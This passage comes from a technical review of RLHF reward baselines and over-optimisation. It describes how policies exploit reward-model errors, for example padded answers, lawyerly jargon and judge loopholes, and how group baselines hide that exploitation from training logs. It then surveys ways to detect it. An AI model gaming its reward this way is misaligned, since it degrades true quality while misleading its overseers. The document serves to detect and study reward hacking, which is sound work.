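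PAR probably delays exploitation more than it removes the incentive. At the optimum of the penalised objective, a reward between 0 and 1 can raise the probability of one response relative to another by a factor of at most e^(1/β). This factor is about 150 when β = 0.2, which is a meaningful limit, but Fu and colleagues used β = 0.005, which gives e²⁰⁰, too large to matter in practice. They report that PAR hardly improves the best checkpoint and mainly widens the period in which it is safe to stop training. They also found that the reward model's estimated preference tracked the judge's verdicts only up to about 0.8, which corresponds to a score 1.4 points above the reference.

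Replacing σ with a steeper function brings the reward closer to a rank, meaning the share of reference responses that the new response outscores. A very large error then raises the reward no more than a small one can. But a response that beats every reference by only 0.01 points also earns the full reward, so a rank exaggerates small differences between near-tied responses, as dividing by the standard deviation does.

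The benefit of PAR was much smaller with GRPO. On Llama-3.1-8B, the win rate fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 with the raw score and ended near 0.62 with PAR. On Qwen3-4B, the final win rate was slightly higher with the raw score (0.84) than with PAR (0.81). Fu and colleagues attribute the smaller benefit to GRPO's lack of a value model, since PAR helped most where large rewards made the value model's predictions unstable. The value model is therefore also a plausible source of the gain from contrastive rewards.

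GRPO's division may be another reason. Suppose four responses score 4, 4.5, 5 and 5.5 points above a single reference.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAR reward | 0.982 | 0.989 | 0.993 | 0.996 |
| Normalised advantage with PAR | −1.53 | −0.20 | 0.62 | 1.11 |
| Normalised advantage with raw scores | −1.34 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 1.34 |

PAR deliberately makes the differences tiny, and the division enlarges them again. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* reports a similar failure with agents, where normalisation within the group undid limits on the reward.

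A reference score also has a different role when the reward model is still being trained. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, train the reward model to give low scores to the responses it would rank highest, while still fitting the human comparisons. They measure these scores relative to a reference policy. Without that reference, the reward model could meet the new objective by lowering all its scores equally, which wouldn't affect its fit to the comparisons. The reference score depends on the parameters being trained, so subtracting it changes the result. On TL;DR, summaries chosen as the best of several by the pessimistic reward model won 39.2% of comparisons with human-written summaries, up from 32.0% with the ordinary reward model.

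## Spotting reward-model errors that the baseline conceals

A policy can exploit a reward-model error for a long time before anyone notices. Once every response to a prompt has the error, the advantages contain no trace of it, so it no longer affects the update. The people running the training can also miss it if they watch only metrics that stay flat while the policy drifts.

A reward-model error shared by all responses drops out of the expected update with or without a baseline. The baseline only affects whether the error shows up in the logs. If a program records advantages instead of rewards, its plot may stay flat at zero throughout training.

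### How padding takes over

Suppose the policy answers a prompt in one of two ways. An honest answer has a true quality of 1, and the reward model gives it a reward of 1. A padded answer has a true quality of 0.5 but gets a reward of 2. The starting model pads 10% of its answers. There is no KL penalty, and the policy's only parameter is the log-odds of padding.

| Share of padded answers | 10% | 50% | 90% | 99% |
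|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.505 |
| Proxy reward | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.99 |
| Mean advantage over the group mean | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean advantage over the greedy output | +0.1 | +0.5 or −0.5 | −0.1 | −0.01 |
| Gain over the starting model's answers | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.89 |
| Average push towards padding | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.0099 |

When the baseline is the group mean, the advantages in every group average to zero whatever the rewards are, because deviations from a mean always add up to zero. The same is true of the leave-one-out baseline. When between 10% and 90% of responses are padded, the update pushes strongly towards padding, but the average advantage in the logs stays at zero.

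With the greedy baseline, the average reward minus the baseline does change during training, but it is easy to misread. When 10% of samples are padded, the greedy output is honest and scores 1, so the average sample beats it by 0.1. Once more than half are padded, the greedy output is padded too and scores 2, so the average sample falls short of it. At exactly 50%, the sign depends on how the program breaks the tie. The difference only compares the policy's samples with its own greedy output, and the two converge as the policy becomes more certain. Someone who took it for a measure of progress would think that the policy had got worse by the time 90% of samples were padded and had almost recovered by 99%.

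A running average or a value model lags behind the rewards, so the mean advantage is usually slightly positive while the proxy reward rises. This is a weak sign of drift, and it fades when the reward levels off.

Comparing the policy with the starting model's answers gives a much clearer signal. Their average reward stays at 1.1, and the policy's gain over them reaches 0.89. This gain measures how far the policy has moved on the reward model's scale, but not whether the change is harmful. The curve would look the same if the policy's answers had really improved by 0.89 points.

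### When every answer has the fault

In the last column of the table, the push towards padding has almost vanished. The error used to affect only some responses and now affects nearly all of them, so it acts like a prompt offset. With 99% padding, about 92% of groups of eight contain only padded answers, and every advantage in those groups is zero. Dividing by the standard deviation can't help, because the rewards in those groups have no differences to enlarge. The few mixed groups still push the policy towards padding.

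Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove a general version of this slowdown. They define reward variance as the variance of rewards across the policy's responses to one prompt, not the variance of gradient estimates. When reward variance is low, the gradient of the expected reward is small, however accurate the reward model is. Raising either the proxy reward or the true reward by a fixed amount then takes time at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the reward variance. A thousandfold drop in the variance raises this lower bound tenfold.

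The theorem assumes exact gradients, very small steps, and a policy that starts at the KL penalty's reference model. It therefore doesn't cover the case where the policy has already drifted and the penalty pulls it back. In the padding example, the gradients from the penalty and the reward both contain the factor p(1−p), where p is the share of padded answers, so they shrink together. At 99% padding, the penalty outweighs the reward only if β is above about 0.15. With β = 0.2, training would settle at 94% padding.

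*Rethinking Reward Signals in Video GRPO* (2025) describes the same problem in video-generation models, where the differences between scores can shrink during training until they no longer guide the policy.

Small advantages also make a late repair slow. Suppose developers correct the reward model so that padded answers score 0.5. The push away from padding is 0.045 if 90% of answers are padded, but only 0.005 at 99%. With a constant learning rate, getting back to 50% takes about eight times as long from 99% as from 90%. If the policy no longer produces any honest answers, the update has nothing to reinforce. Going back to an earlier checkpoint is often quicker.

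Some faults may be present in all responses from the start. In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B separately with RLOO (four samples per prompt), DPO, and the related method ORPO. They showed each model the same text in African American English and in Standard American English, and compared which personality traits and jobs it associated with the speaker. None of the three methods changed these covert associations much.

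The associations more likely remained because the preference data contained few comparisons that bear on dialect than because RLOO subtracts a baseline. Barnhart and colleagues say that preference datasets often don't contrast good and bad responses clearly enough. If all four of RLOO's samples reflect the same attitude, their advantages contain no information about it, but DPO and ORPO also left the associations in place, and they don't subtract a baseline from sampled rewards.

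### Evidence from training runs

Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) is the usual reference for over-optimisation. Their setup replaces human judges with a "gold" reward model, which labels the preference data. A proxy reward model learns from those labels, and the gold model's scores measure true quality during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) credits Gao and colleagues with establishing the pattern for learned reward models.

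*Rubric Dropout* found the same pattern when the reward came from a written rubric. In a run on medical questions, the proxy and gold scores both rose at first. The gold score, measured on a different benchmark, HealthBench-Hard, peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 points. In a run on science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

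*Better Call Reward* (2026) measured accuracy on 84 held-out legal-reasoning examples early in a 476-step GRPO run.

| Step | Proxy reward | True accuracy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.350 | 0.500 | 0.001 |
| 30 | −0.342 | 0.440 | 0.002 |
| 45 | −0.088 | 0.333 | 0.007 |

The fall from 0.500 to 0.333 amounts to only 14 examples, but a larger test also showed a decline. Of 320 held-out examples, training turned 141 correct answers into wrong ones and only 4 wrong answers into correct ones. The KL divergence was still tiny at step 45, so an alarm based on it would probably have missed the early decline. The average advantage over the group mean, before clipping or length weighting, would have been zero at all three steps.

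Two other papers report similar results with GRPO. In *STAR-GRPO*, a judge that scored responses against a rubric during training disagreed more and more with an independent evaluator. *GRPO-Guard* (2025) found that, in image generation, the proxy scores of existing GRPO methods rose quickly while their gold scores dropped sharply.

The greedy baseline didn't prevent a decline either. Li and colleagues used ReMax to train Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 with a public reward model, UltraRM-13B, on prompts from three sources. The table gives the AlpacaEval win rate and the MT-Bench score out of 10. In AlpacaEval, GPT-4 compares answers to 805 questions with those of an older OpenAI model. Before ReMax training, the model scored 92.78% on AlpacaEval and 7.516 on MT-Bench.

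| Source of prompts | 10,000 prompts | 20,000 prompts | 40,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | 94.28% / 7.606 | 94.78% / 7.739 | 92.80% / 7.534 |
| LMSYS chats | 94.40% / 7.584 | 93.91% / 7.659 | 92.86% / 7.638 |
| UltraFeedback | 94.29% / 7.578 | 93.41% / 7.569 | 93.11% / 7.538 |

With ShareGPT prompts, doubling the number of prompts from 20,000 to 40,000 erased almost the whole gain on AlpacaEval. Li and colleagues call this over-optimisation and conclude that training needs regularisation. The win rate fell by 1.98 points, or 16 questions. If the two results were independent, the standard error of that drop would be about 1.2 points, so this comparison alone isn't conclusive. Win rates were lower at 40,000 prompts than at 10,000 for all three prompt sources, which makes chance a less likely explanation, though the comparisons share the same test questions and so aren't fully independent.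 The MT-Bench results fit this pattern less well, since the score with LMSYS prompts was higher at 40,000 than at 10,000.

These scores also don't show whether the proxy reward was still rising, which the usual definition of over-optimisation requires. But if the decline is real, they are evidence against Li and colleagues' suggestion that the greedy baseline's higher variance late in training might be useful protection, because that variance didn't prevent the decline.

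For the leave-one-out baseline, the evidence is thinner, since Ahmadian and colleagues didn't study over-optimisation.

These studies show that proxy reward and quality can diverge with GRPO and probably with ReMax, but none isolates the baseline as the cause of missed errors, because none varies only the baseline while measuring quality independently. Fu and colleagues' PPO runs come closest. Quality collapsed both with raw scores and after subtracting a running mean, but the runs that subtracted the mean also rescaled the rewards.

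A direct test would need two parts. The first would train with several baselines on the same reward model and compare true quality at equal proxy reward. The second would give one group of people the advantage logs from a run and another group the raw reward logs from the same run, then record when each group noticed the decline.

### Raw rewards and fixed references

Developers can check for hidden errors in several ways. A good first check is to log the reward model's raw score next to the advantage, with the KL penalty and the baseline as separate curves. This needs no extra computation because the program has already calculated all four values. In the padding example, the raw score rises from 1.1 to 1.99 while the mean advantage stays at zero.

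A raw score can rise through either improvement or exploitation. It is also noisy if each batch contains different prompts. With the spreads from the earlier example (a variance of 2.2 between prompts and 1.2 within them), the mean of 128 prompts with four samples each has a standard error of about 0.14, almost all of it from the choice of prompts. That noise can obscure a slow drift for many steps.

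The next check therefore uses reference answers to a fixed list of prompts set aside for this purpose. The starting model can easily generate these answers, and human-written ones are a useful addition. The reward model doesn't change, so it needs to score each reference only once. At regular intervals, the current policy answers the same prompts, and the program logs its average gain in reward over the references. Subtracting the reference scores cancels the prompt offsets, and with eight answers per model to each of 200 prompts, the standard error falls to about 0.04.

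Reference answers also give a scale for judging the policy's scores. *STAR-GRPO* plots the score of a reference answer, 8.9, as a horizontal line across its training curves. If a policy's answers score far above good answers written by people, either they are exceptionally good or the reward model scores them too high. The gain alone doesn't show which, so the answers are worth a closer look.

Logging this curve takes almost no extra work if the training program already subtracts a fixed reference. A team that trains with the leave-one-out or greedy baseline can still log it, because the update doesn't have to use the quantity being monitored.

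### Length, repeated phrases and spread

Length is the obvious feature to track. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, lists longer responses among the ways RLHF-trained models game their rewards. In *Better Call Reward*, the legal model's answers grew by 86 words each and included more citations and legal jargon. A score for how lawyerly the answers looked rose from 0.84 to 0.98, close to its maximum, while accuracy collapsed.

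Answers can also get shorter. In *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026), a simple GRPO setup gained reward at first, then collapsed into very short answers while the KL divergence rose. Requiring a minimum length stabilized training. An alarm should therefore trigger on any large change in length, and the log should include the share of answers that hit the maximum length. In *STAR-GRPO*, a run that exploited its reward reached the limit of 2,048 tokens early in training.

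A change in length doesn't prove that the reward model is at fault. In the Llama runs by Ahmadian and colleagues, responses averaged 47.2 tokens with the running average, 58.6 with leave-one-out and two samples, and 60.6 with four. The win rates judged by GPT-4 rose in the same order, so the longer responses may have been better, or the judge may have preferred them for their length. DPO's responses were much longer, at 104.4 tokens, but won slightly less often than leave-one-out's, so length alone can't explain the win rates.

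A program can catch repeated phrases by counting short sequences of words and listing those whose frequency has risen most since the start of training. This can reveal an unexpected catchphrase, but not faults with no fixed wording, such as false confidence or invented facts.

Once a feature looks suspicious, developers can test whether the reward model raises the score for it by removing it from some responses, leaving the rest of the text unchanged, and scoring both versions. In the padding example, the trimmed answer scores 1 instead of 2. This test works even when every answer is padded, though by then any correlation between length and reward within a prompt would have disappeared. People still have to decide whether the padding makes the answer worse.

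The spread of rewards within each prompt should have its own curve. In the example, the variance equals the push towards padding, so it rises from 0.09 to 0.25 and then falls to 0.0099. A single reading is ambiguous, because the variance is 0.09 at both 10% and 90% padding, but a rise followed by a fall suggests that one kind of answer has taken over. With GRPO, the program must log the standard deviation before dividing by it, because normalised advantages stay the same size even as the scores converge.

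A falling spread in reward scores can mean that the policy has settled on good answers, that it has settled on bad ones, or that the reward model can't tell the policy's answers apart. Developers can use the spread to decide when to read a sample of responses and which prompts to start with.

### A reward model trained on other data

None of the checks so far measures quality independently of the reward model. A second reward model or a judge can do so if it plays no part in training. *Designing Reward Signals for Portable Query Generation* (2026) trained models to write search queries for a job site, using a judge based on Qwen3-8B. Llama-3.3-70B, which is from a different model family, then scored the results using a rubric held back from training. One GRPO variant scored 0.036 below the supervised model it was meant to improve on. The study treats differences within 0.03 as ties, so this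 is a small but measurable loss.

The second model is useful only if it makes different mistakes. Suppose the people who labeled the preference data tended to pick the longer answer. Any reward model trained on that data can learn to reward length, whatever its architecture or starting weights. Subtracting one model's score from another's then removes the shared error, just as subtracting a baseline does, and leaves only the errors that differ.

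In the padding example, suppose a judge trained on the same comparisons as the reward model scores honest answers 1 and padded answers 1.9. Its average rises to 1.89 at 99% padding, which seems to confirm the improvement. If a judge trained on other data scores padded answers 0.6, its average falls to 0.60. Two datasets may still share a bias if the same people or the same language model labelled both.

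Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, tested how well disagreement between reward models predicts response quality. They trained two reward models on the same preference data in different random orders and measured quality with a gold model. The correlation between disagreement and quality was only −0.05 on ordinary responses from the starting model, but −0.70 on unusual responses chosen to make the models disagree. Strong disagreement is therefore a good reason to inspect a response, but agreement is weak evidence that the response is good.

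Bukharin and colleagues also found poor responses that leading reward models scored highly, including text without punctuation and text with random words in the middle. Because they searched for responses on which two models disagreed, their results show that reward models have many separate errors, but not how many errors the models share. They cite a series of papers in which averaging several reward models slowed reward hacking but didn't prevent it.

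For prompts with a known correct answer, developers can avoid a second learned model. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) has the policy answer each of 100 fixed problems twice every 10 steps. It tracks the share of answers that are wrong but accepted by the training judge, broken down by type of loophole. It measures the rise in this share from step 0, so that the judge's initial mistakes don't count as exploitation.

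A loophole that the policy uses 1% of the time has about a 13% chance of not appearing in 200 answers. Even if no loophole appears, the judge may have flaws that the policy hasn't learned to exploit. The study tested a judge built to accept any answer without a box around the final result. Without examples to start it off, the policy produced only 5 such answers in 76,800 samples and never learned to exploit the flaw. Another policy or a longer run might have found it.

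### People comparing checkpoints

The last check is to have people compare two responses to the same prompt, shown in random order and without revealing which checkpoint produced each. The comparisons should include checkpoints from the middle of the run, because a final model can beat the starting model and still be clearly worse than an intermediate one. In the medical run in *Rubric Dropout*, quality peaked around step 240 of 600.

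The sample should include random prompts, which give a fair estimate of the average, and a separate set with the largest gains in proxy reward, where exploitation is most likely. Reading the outputs can also reveal faults that no metric covers. In *GRPO-Guard*, the older methods showed no significant drop in the results with PickScore, a model of people's preferences between images, but their images still showed clear reward hacking.

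Human comparisons are expensive and, as Bukharin and colleagues point out, can easily miss small faults. If people prefer the earlier checkpoint 60% of the time, about 100 comparisons put the result two standard errors from an even split. At 55%, it takes about 400. A fault that affects one prompt in fifty could go unnoticed in either case unless someone specifically looks for it.

Human evaluators can also share the reward model's errors, because it learned from human choices. If hurried labelers preferred padded answers, a new group working at the same speed may prefer them too. Evaluators are more likely to notice such errors if they have more time and are asked to check claims and citations instead of choosing the answer that looks better.
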